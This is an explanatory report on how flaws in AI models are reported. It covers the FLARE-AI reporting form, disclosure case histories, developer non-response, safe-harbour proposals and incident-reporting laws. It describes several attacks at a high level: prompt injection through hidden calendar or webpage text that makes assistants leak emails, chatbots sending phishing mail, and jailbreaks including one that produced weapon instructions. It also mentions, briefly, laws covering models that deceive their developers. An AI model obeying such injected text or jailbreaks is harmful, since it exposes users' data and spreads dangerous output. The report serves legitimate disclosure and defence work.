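Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the normal process.

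The other two answers determine which of four types the report is. If the flaw has caused harm, the report is a security incident report when an attacker could use the flaw and a real-world incident report otherwise. If the flaw has not yet caused harm, the report is a vulnerability report when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard report otherwise. Reporters do not need to know these terms.

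The remaining steps depend on earlier answers. Questions about an attacker's methods appear only if malicious use is plausible, and a reporter who selects "psychological" harm sees narrower options such as harassment. Selecting an AI product shows links to the developer's policies, so the reporter can identify a rule the behaviour may break. Reporters who do not know which model they used can choose "unknown".

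Six fields are required: a reporter identifier, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably does not have to reveal a name. The full version has up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and the reporter's plans for publication.

After filling in the form, the reporter can download the report as JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information in a fixed way. A recipient's software can then find the affected model or the severity without anyone retyping it. A second format, JSON-LD, also links the labels to shared definitions, which helps software match reports about the same product. The team designed both so that software could convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and others already use.

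A machine-readable report can still be wrong. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description says the researcher extracted complete matrices from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The report also marks the flaw as having caused real-world harm, which is debatable for a researcher's demonstration. Software could process both entries without flagging a problem, and the harm entry determines the report's type.

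The website suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, but the reporter decides who, if anyone, gets the report. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. Downdetector, a site that tracks internet outages, depends on collecting all its users' reports in one place, so *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) is misleading in this respect when it compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector.

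Longpre and colleagues note that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract people who wanted to exploit them. But without one, FLARE-AI cannot count how many people have reported the same flaw or connect reports that look unrelated. Only a recipient could spot a common cause, as the DEF CON panel did with OLMo's filter, and only from the reports people chose to send it.

### Reports that are illegal to possess

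A researcher who finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children cannot safely treat those images like other evidence. Longpre and colleagues describe the offences involved as strict liability, meaning that good intentions may be no defence. Automatic delivery would increase the risk, since a single upload could send copies to a developer, a coordinator and several databases.

Child safety organisations recommended two separate reports. The reporter would send the prompts and images to an authority such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that authority's instructions. The reporter would then use FLARE-AI to submit a second report identifying the model and the existence of a risk, with no images and little or no free text.

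FLARE-AI takes a stricter approach. If the reporter answers yes to the opening question, the form explains where to report the material and does not accept a standard submission. Some people will classify the problem differently, so the warning can also appear when they select categories such as harm to children or human rights.

This protects reporters and recipients, but the developer may not learn about the flaw unless the authority or the reporter tells it. The two-report approach would have reduced that risk, but FLARE-AI would have had to keep illegal details out of the second report, and one mistake could be serious. For a new system with few staff of its own to check submissions, refusing such reports seems safer.

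### One report about two developers

Suppose a researcher discovers that two email assistants, from the invented companies Alder and Birch, can be tricked by hidden text in a calendar invitation. She tests both on accounts she created for the purpose and fills in FLARE-AI as follows:

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | No |
| Could someone misuse it? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
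| Affected systems | Alder Assistant 3, website; Birch Mail 2, phone app |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection |
| Description | Hidden text can make the assistant send a user's recent emails to a stranger |
| Impact | Loss of privacy; high severity for the individual, moderate for society |
| Evidence | 50 attempts on each: 31 successes with Alder, 18 with Birch; logs attached |
| Publication | Not yet public; she plans to publish after 90 days |

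Her answers produce a vulnerability report. Under its rules, FLARE-AI would suggest sending it to Alder and Birch, because she named their products, and to CERT/CC, because the flaw concerns security. It might also suggest a database such as AVID. She should not send the report to any public database until the companies have fixed the flaw, because doing so would largely defeat the 90-day embargo. Longpre and colleagues describe a form of routing in which developers would receive the full technical details and incident databases would receive only the public information.

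Sending the same report to both companies saves time but tells each one about an unfixed flaw in a competitor's product. She could prepare two versions or send the report only to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University, which runs CERT/CC, quotes its technical director of threat analysis, Lauren McIlvenny, as saying reporters usually don't check whether other vendors share a weakness. CERT/CC could examine other email assistants, warn their makers and issue a CVE ID.

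It is less clear where to send a report about a flaw unrelated to security. If both assistants gave parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine when asked in Portuguese, the report would describe a hazard. The developers and AVID would be natural recipients, but a security coordinator could help less. Many developers' disclosure policies also exclude false answers, so it would be easier to submit the report through FLARE-AI than to find someone responsible for acting on it.

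### Short forms and detailed reports

Reporters and recipients want different things from a form. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting. Developers asked for more information, including the country, how the reporter accessed the model, and a way to find the conversation in their own logs. A developer can lose hours because a detail is missing, but the reporter may be unable to supply it. Academics pointed out, for example, that outsiders often can't know whether a closed model's behaviour comes from its training data or from its hidden instructions.

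The best length for a form depends on how many usable reports it produces and how much analysts have to read to find them. Suppose 100 people have found flaws. With a long form, 30 finish and 27 of their reports are usable. With a short form, 80 finish and 32 of their reports are usable. The short form produces five more usable reports, but analysts have to read 50 more reports in total. That may be worthwhile for dangerous flaws but not for minor ones. Longpre and colleagues did not measure these rates for any of the forms.

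Their compromise is to require little, hide irrelevant questions and encourage people to add more. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee useful reports. Someone can complete the six required items by describing one bad answer from a model, without recording how often it occurred. The DEF CON panel kept sending back reports like that. FLARE-AI offers definitions and prompts, but it has no equivalent of the panel to advise reporters on what is missing.

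Forms with few compulsory fields can still put people off. AVID says almost all of its early submitters found filling in a long form a chore, although the AVID form in the survey has only six compulsory fields, the same number as FLARE-AI. The early submitters may have used a different version, or they may have objected to the optional fields too. AVID's solution is a software agent that drafts a report from a single web address. This should save effort when someone has already described the flaw online, but it won't help with a flaw that is still secret, and someone has to check the draft for mistakes.

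The same tension affects anonymity. An anonymous report protects an employee or contractor who fears retaliation, but the recipient cannot ask them for missing details or agree on a publication date with them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat reporter anonymity and the action that follows a report as separate design choices, but in practice anonymity limits that action. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help, so the person who bears the risk decides whether to give them.

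### Who accepts the reports

Accounts of FLARE-AI differ on how many organisations receive its reports. The paper describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and commitments from several organisations to connect their systems. Knight writes that the code can route reports to model makers and to MITRE. But Zhu and colleagues, in an announcement published the same day as Knight's article, described the website as a demonstration that delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them. They did not name the organisations. For other recipients, the site produced a list of suggested destinations and a downloadable report.

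These accounts are compatible if the paper and Knight were describing what the system could do, while Zhu and colleagues were describing what it did at launch. The connection to CERT/CC is the clearest, since Carnegie Mellon has confirmed it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also described reports going directly into CERT/CC's process, but they called the project early-stage and said it depended on AI companies choosing to engage. None of these accounts names a developer that had begun to accept routed reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting reports.

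For the invented email flaw, the researcher could therefore rely on FLARE-AI to reach CERT/CC, but she should also send the downloaded report to Alder and Birch herself. The website's guide to 15 reporting systems, which people can sort by organisation and type of flaw, would still help her find the right forms. The guide solves much of the first problem in the survey without needing any recipient's cooperation.

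More connections would also create more work. If 1,000 people each send a weak report to five recipients, analysts have 5,000 reports to sort. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes have to handle large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need credible organisations behind them. FLARE-AI does not check whether a report is valid, so each recipient has to check it separately unless a shared body does so for all of them.

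### Databases as recipients

A database can preserve evidence that a model's developer might ignore and help people see whether a problem keeps returning. Among existing databases, MITRE ATLAS organises the ways people attack AI systems, while AVID also covers unintended failures. The AI Incident Database concentrates on events that have occurred. Its criteria are fairly open, and it encourages people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway.

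AVID's system for classifying reports is especially useful for flaws that depend on frequency. AVID calls a report an "issue" if it rests on one example or a handful, and an "advisory" if it describes several incidents without measuring them. A "measurement" includes data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that passes a critical threshold or statistical test. The 31 successes in 50 attempts against Alder would count as a measurement, while a screenshot of one success would be an issue. AVID can therefore keep a weak report without giving it the same standing as a strong one. AVID is still rebuilding its collection. It has prioritized reports and has not yet published new records in its separate category of vulnerabilities.

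These databases were meant to be part of a larger network that companies and governments would also contribute to. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that this has not happened as he hoped in the eight years since he began work on the AI Incident Database. He blames legal liability. A company that carefully documents how its product hurt someone may have to give that document to the person's lawyers. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information, but they avoid calling them records of harm.

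McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments have long collected such data and companies are less likely to resist. That is probably the easiest way to start, and it fits FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC. But it would delay official collection of data on harms that developers' own policies already tend to exclude, such as discrimination and false information. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would take a broader approach by having NIST maintain a central database of AI flaws.

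Liability could also affect whether developers join FLARE-AI. A company that agrees to receive routed reports can no longer easily claim it never heard about a flaw. But refusing a report protects the company less if the same report has gone to CERT/CC or a database, because a record exists anyway. Sending reports to several recipients may therefore put some pressure on developers even before they join.

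### What remains untested

Longpre and colleagues leave for future research whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, makes triage more efficient, or improves coordination. They also have no evidence that developers fix more flaws because of it. In sessions with security researchers, the team found confusing terms and missing options, which they corrected, but did not compare FLARE-AI with the forms it is meant to improve on. The paper says that showing people only relevant fields reduces the number who give up, but it provides no figures.

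A fair comparison would randomly assign volunteers to FLARE-AI or the existing forms and have them all report the same set of known flaws. Researchers could record how many people finished, how long they took and which details they left out. Analysts who did not know the purpose of the study could try to reproduce each flaw from the report alone. The volunteers should include people such as nurses and lawyers, since security researchers already know what a good report looks like. Measuring how the forms affect fixes would take longer and require developers to disclose what they did with each report.

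## What happened to researchers who reported flaws

Researchers rarely describe what happened after they reported a flaw. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, wrote in *Talking Trojan* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022) that papers typically describe a vulnerability but include little about its disclosure and repair. In the accounts that exist, outcomes range from a fix within about six weeks to no human reply.

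### Reports that led to fixes

In July 2023, researchers testing ChatGPT for another project noticed that an odd prompt made it behave strangely. By the end of the month they had worked out that it was repeating its training data. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their public summary, says they recovered several megabytes of text for about $200, and one example contained a real email address and phone number. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that they also sent drafts to the makers of five open models they had studied, and that the attack on ChatGPT did not seem to work on any other commercial model they tested.

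The fix was incomplete. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the problem had eased after the team worked with OpenAI, but the site's reporter could still reproduce it on a version hosted by Microsoft. Publishing the method probably made people using that version less safe. The researchers warned that blocking one prompt is easy but leaves the memorised text in the model, where another prompt may extract it. Cattell and colleagues cite the case as an example of cooperation, which fairly describes how the two sides shared information.

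Reporting went more smoothly for a 2024 attack that copied part of a commercial language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* says its authors worked with every affected company so that defences were in place before they published. They also sent advance copies to companies whose models might be affected. Another group found the same vulnerability at about the same time, which supports the paper's argument that attackers would have found it too. This kind of flaw was easy to report because most disclosure policies that mention model theft accept reports of it.

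Jailbreaks are harder to report. Dave Kuszmar found one in ChatGPT in November 2024 and, according to SC Media, tried and failed to reach OpenAI directly. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI referred him to its bug bounty platform, and that the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He then went to CERT/CC, which notified OpenAI on 16 December and reproduced the jailbreak. 45 days later, CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which said that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

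The note quotes an OpenAI spokesperson telling Kuszmar, "We appreciate you for disclosing your findings." This is one of the few public accounts from a developer, but it does not explain what OpenAI changed or why his earlier attempts failed. The later attempt probably succeeded because of the coordinator, though journalists at BleepingComputer were also investigating the jailbreak and their questions may have helped.

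Bounty programmes have also produced good outcomes. A researcher used Mozilla's AI bounty to disclose other ways to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards. SecurityWeek could not reproduce them by the time it published, and took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched them. However, a few failed attempts are weak evidence of a patch because a model's answers vary.

In 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes one flaw that let De Ceukelaire make a company's chatbot send a phishing email from the company's own address. The companies that paid him accepted his reports, but they may not have fixed the flaws. He had the advantage of reporting damage that any security team would recognise.

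### Reports that drew little response

Barton-Cooper reported a much more dangerous kind of output to xAI, now SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, using the safety address its policy gives for reporting model problems. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave described the exchange in August 2026 without revealing the jailbreak method. Their account does not establish whether xAI fixed the jailbreak, which it could have done without replying.

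Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. A user can label an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, but the complaint form warns that Google may take no action. The researchers could not track what happened to their reports by either route. Their trial cannot show how Google uses the labels it collects from millions of people.

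In September 2025 FireTail, a security company, told Google that attackers could hide instructions for Gemini in text invisible to the user. Google replied that it would take no action, according to Cybersecurity News, and FireTail published its findings. FireTail had built a detector for such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to publicise them. But it also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed the hidden text, which suggests that Google could have done the same.

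Even a coordinator may get few public answers. In March 2025, CERT/CC began notifying companies about two jailbreaks, one of them found by Kuszmar, that worked on most of the leading chatbots. It contacted seven companies before publishing *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) on 25 April. Five had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC wrote that various companies provided statements and changed their services, but six of the seven company entries record that it received no statement. Readers therefore cannot tell which companies fixed the problem.

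Personal contacts at AI companies help researchers get attention for a flaw, but don't guarantee that the company will act on it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has many such contacts. Gleave says that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act. He and Barton-Cooper have had to approach people they know on the relevant teams to get attention for a jailbreak, which most outsiders can't do.

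### One technique reported to two industries

The most informative case is a pair of disclosures by Boucher and his colleagues in 2021. They had found that invisible or misleading characters could make a computer read text differently from a person. In language software, this could produce a wrong translation or hide hate speech from a filter. In programming tools, it could hide malicious instructions from someone checking the code. The team told four suppliers of language systems and 19 suppliers of programming tools, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*.

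Most of the programming teams acted on the report. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes a 99-day embargo that ended with patches or warnings from GitHub, Visual Studio Code, the Rust programming language and many others. But Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because it does not make the tools people use to review code.

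The language suppliers did far less. More than two years after the team contacted them, only Google had made a noticeable change, and its translation system was still vulnerable to one version of the attack. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, Microsoft was working on a fix in 2022, but Boucher's later account does not mention one.

Boucher suggests that the difference arose because retraining a large model is slow and expensive, because data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than programmers are, and because journalists paid less attention to the language attack. The cost of retraining can't be the whole explanation, because some of the defences he proposed would clean up the text before it reached the model and so require no retraining.

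Some of the difference in response may also have come from how hard the team pushed, and not from anything peculiar to AI. The team approached the suppliers of language systems through individual contacts because it did not expect bounty programmes to accept the reports. For the programming tools, it used bounty platforms, CERT/CC and two CVE IDs, and launched a website that drew more than 42,000 views in two days. Boucher noticed that companies paid more attention once he added the CVE IDs to his emails.

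### Too few staff, or nobody responsible

The simplest explanation for silence is that too few people are reading too many reports. There is good evidence for this in ordinary software. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), researchers who reported leaks of personal data through links in text messages got no response about 132 internet domains and could not reach anyone about another 27. One company said it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had assumed theirs was a scam too, although the researchers routinely sent supporting evidence and steps to reproduce the leak.

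AI tools are adding to the load of reports. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks. An analyst who handles such reports said duplicates now arrive in waves within days of a discovery.

None of this shows how many people at xAI or Google read reports about models. OpenAI dealt with Kuszmar's jailbreak once CERT/CC had passed it on, which suggests that staffing wasn't the company's only problem. His report may not have reached the right people before then.

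Boucher suggests a related explanation, that no team is responsible for the problem. A security team may think machine-learning staff should handle a model's behaviour, while those staff think security should handle an attack. A report could then go unanswered even if the company hired more people for both teams. This fits the AI cases better than understaffing alone, and it would explain why Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to find the right person themselves.

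### Developers grading their own flaws

A developer also has an interest in deciding that its flaws are minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. FAR.AI's disputes over severity are consistent with this. So is DeepSeek's response to CERT/CC, which called one of the 2025 jailbreaks a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC's note gives DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected" but also lists DeepSeek among the services on which the jailbreak worked.

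But a low severity rating isn't necessarily dishonest. CERT/CC itself described the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own, and thought the risk came mainly from their working on so many services. Oracle also had a reasonable technical argument for its refusal. Researchers have their own incentive to exaggerate, since a severe flaw brings them more money and attention. According to earlier studies cited by Piao and colleagues, disputes over severity, slow replies and thin feedback are also common when people report flaws in ordinary software.

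The cases show that developers have a motive to understate severity and that outsiders sometimes disagree with them, but not how often developers misjudge it. To find out, independent experts could rate the severity of a sample of accepted and rejected reports without knowing whose model each one concerned or what the developer had decided. If developers consistently gave lower ratings than the experts, self-interest would be a more convincing explanation than honest disagreement.

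### Fear of creating evidence

A company that investigates a report creates a record that it knew about the flaw, and someone later harmed could use that record in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". McGregor says companies are reluctant to share records of harm because they fear the records will be used against them in court, and the order for OpenAI's chat logs in the New York Times case shows that this fear is realistic.

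Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, before retreating from that position. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it isn't evidence of how the company treats flaw reports. None of the cases above includes an internal message or a former employee's account linking a company's silence to legal advice.

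Ignoring a report would also be a doubtful legal strategy. Barton-Cooper has his email and xAI's automated reply, so a court could still learn that the company had received a warning. Not replying might let xAI avoid recording its own assessment of the danger, but it could also make the company look indifferent. Fear of litigation has the least direct evidence of the three explanations, but a company would also be least likely to admit it.

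### What reporters do when a channel fails

Some people publish the flaws they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X because they do not want to sign a confidentiality agreement. Public pressure can get a company to fix a flaw, and publication can reach companies the person never thought to contact. The makers of the programming language Julia, for example, weren't on Boucher's list but added a defence after reading about the attack. However, attackers can also read what is published.

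Publishing doesn't always mean that private reporting has failed. In August 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red released a series on flaws in AI products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. Its *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Two have titles saying that the company had fixed the flaw, and two more have a CVE ID in the title. The other 25 titles don't indicate whether the flaw was fixed.

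Other reporters tell only one developer, even if the flaw affects several. Bounties encourage this because, as far as Boucher could tell, no major company's bounty covered reports made through CERT/CC. A researcher who wanted to be paid would do better to report separately to each company with a bounty programme, and companies without one might then hear nothing before publication. Some AI bounties also have confidentiality terms that restrict what a participant can tell the company's competitors.

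Academics often seem not to tell vendors about the flaws they find. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacks on language models and defences against them. None of them, including those that tested OpenAI's models, clearly stated that the researchers had told the vendor before publishing, though such statements are common in computer security. Many of the other papers used models the researchers had trained themselves, which left no vendor to tell, or older models such as Google's BERT. Some researchers may have contacted a vendor without mentioning it.

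Researchers who stay completely silent leave the least evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". They take this as a possible sign that skilled people are opting out, though one comment can't show how many. They also cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may be tempted to sell a jailbreak to criminals.

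### Which cases become public

Published cases are a poor guide to how often reporting works, because researchers have more reason to write about a company ignoring them than about getting a polite reply and a fix. Suppose developers handle 80 of 100 reports well and 20 badly. If a tenth of the good experiences and half of the bad ones become public, readers will see eight successes and ten failures, even though only a fifth of all reports went badly.

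Many of the people who gave these accounts also want to change the reporting system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new body to handle jailbreak reports, and Boucher recommends changes to bounty programmes. Their accounts may be accurate, but they chose which experiences to describe. Developers say less about these cases and are no more neutral.

Confidentiality distorts the record in a less predictable way because it can hide both good and bad outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic may have fixed many dangerous jailbreaks through their private biological bounty programs without the public hearing about them. A participant whose valid report was unfairly rejected may also be unable to talk about it.

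Case reports are also weak evidence that reporting causes fixes. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) found security weaknesses at many of the 129 organisations it examined, and the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the serious weaknesses were gone, and the rate was the same whether or not the organisation had received a report. If the researchers had followed only the organisations they warned, they might have credited their reports with all the repairs they saw. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because developers replace their models so often that a jailbreak can stop working even if nobody read the report.

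## Legal protection for reporters and legal duties on developers

People who test a deployed model without permission can lose their accounts and, in principle, face legal action, though most of the researchers described so far lost little except time when a company ignored them. Some companies have promised not to sue people who test in good faith. US lawmakers have focused on requiring the largest developers to report serious incidents to the government, which does little for an outsider who finds a flaw before it hurts anyone.

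### What a tester risks

The most immediate risk for researchers is losing access to the model. Companies' usage policies forbid using their models to produce, for example, malware or hate speech. A researcher who does so to show that the safeguards fail still breaks the policy, and with it the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

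Two US laws add to reporters' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Both laws long predate chatbots, and it is unclear how they apply to someone with a valid account whose request gets past the safeguards. Some violations of either law are crimes. Generating certain images can also be a crime, whatever the purpose.

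In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as work to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". That definition would probably cover showing that a chatbot exposes strangers' files, but it might not cover showing that a hiring model marks down applicants from one ethnic group. CyberScoop has reported the same concern. The policy also applies only to criminal charges, so a company can still sue.

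### Closed accounts and the fear of lawsuits

The enforcement on record has mainly been account closures. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can judge whether the suspensions were fair.

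In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has also blocked the researcher's credit card and email address. Midjourney later added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

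The paper gives no example of a developer suing someone for testing a model's safety, although companies have used both laws against researchers in ordinary software security. The closest case is the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. A researcher who only reports a flaw is in a different position because they have not sued the developer.

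The larger effect is probably deterrence, which is harder to measure. In informal conversations, researchers described waiting to see what happened to others, choosing milder topics, or sharing results only with close contacts. Much of their work used Meta's Llama models, partly because people can run these on their own computers, where no company can cut off their access. The conversations left out anyone too worried to do the research, so they may understate the problem. But the paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and researchers had published a great many jailbreaks by 2024.

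In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply that much of this published work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the same risk. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the studies that researchers were too afraid to do.

### A promise not to sue and a promise of access

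The 2024 proposal asks companies for two commitments, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to bring a DMCA claim against a researcher who follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and waives any terms of use that would forbid it. If someone else sues, the company will say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. It can't promise more because it has no power over prosecutors or other companies. Longpre and colleagues therefore also wanted governments to protect responsible testing from criminal charges.

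The researcher must test only systems that are in scope, report flaws promptly and respect an embargo. They must not disrupt the service or look at other people's data. If they come across such data by accident, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. The safe harbour would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, whereas existing ones have mostly covered security problems such as unauthorised account access.

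The proposal would also stop companies from being the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A researcher relying on such a promise of protection has to trust that the company will still consider the work to be in good faith if the results embarrass it.

The technical safe harbour is a company's promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It is harder to carry out, because the company's moderation software can detect a request for malware but not the reason for it. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data.

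The other solution relies on registration and appeals. Before starting, a researcher files a form with their name, access key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. If the software flags the account, staff look for this form and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, has kept to the plan in their requests, and has broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

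Requiring reporters to have the backing of a recognised institution would make these checks easier but exclude many capable people. The security engineer who earned the most at DEF CON in 2024 was fairly new to language models and might have struggled to find a university to vouch for him. A record of valid reports could be accepted instead, though newcomers would still need a way to start one.

### Would malicious users claim protection?

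Criminals might also call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people do, which a company or court can examine afterwards. Someone who steals data, sells a jailbreak or never reports it has broken the conditions and has no protection. Malicious use remains illegal, and the company can still act against it.

Prior registration makes it harder to pose as a researcher. Suppose a company's software flags 1,000 accounts in a week, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If anyone could keep an account by claiming to do research, the other 980 users would have good reason to claim it. A company that exempts only people who registered beforehand has perhaps a few dozen forms to check and can treat the remaining accounts as usual.

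This reply works better for the legal promise than for the technical one. A court can wait for evidence before deciding whether someone acted in good faith, but a company has to decide right away whether to keep answering an account that is asking about nerve agents. A criminal could register, report a minor flaw and keep a worse one secret. Even an honest researcher could lose control of the dangerous answers they obtain.

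Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". They argue that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That may be true of a determined government, but it is less convincing for an amateur who needs the model's help. The original paper more cautiously acknowledges that the trade-off needs more empirical study. A sensible compromise would be to generally protect researchers from lawsuits but limit continued access for the most dangerous topics to people the company or a trusted institution has vetted.

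Borderline conduct would remain difficult to judge under either promise. The standard safe harbour that HackerOne offers companies on its bug bounty platform excludes research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful. If the two sides disagree about good faith, it refers them to common practice in security research, but AI testing has fewer established practices to consult.

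### What companies and governments have adopted

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal in January 2024. The exact scope remained unclear. In March, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking other companies to offer similar protection. By June, according to Klyman and colleagues, several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

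HackerOne (2026) announced a standard promise for AI testing, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it agree to take no legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if third parties make claims. These commitments closely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but neither would stop a company from suspending an account.

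A ready-made text is easy to adopt, but not all companies use it. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account and found that 171, or 29 per cent, had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. The sample may not represent programmes the account could not see. The audit also doesn't show how many companies adopted the newer AI version, or whether those without the standard text had written good terms of their own.

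Governments have offered less. Congress told the Defense Department to create a bug bounty for the AI models it uses, but limited it to security vulnerabilities. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported exempting research into AI bias and safety from Section 1201, the copyright provision that bans bypassing digital protections. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. That reasoning strengthens the case for a promise of access, since a copyright exemption wouldn't require a company to restore a researcher's account.

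### Who must report what

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused harm. Older rules cover some consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no duty to disclose it.

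California and New York have passed laws to fill part of this gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its reporting duties are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities.

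| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Can outsiders file a report? | Yes | Yes | No, but they can complain about breaches of the Act |
| Do flaws count before harm? | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Generally no |
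| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

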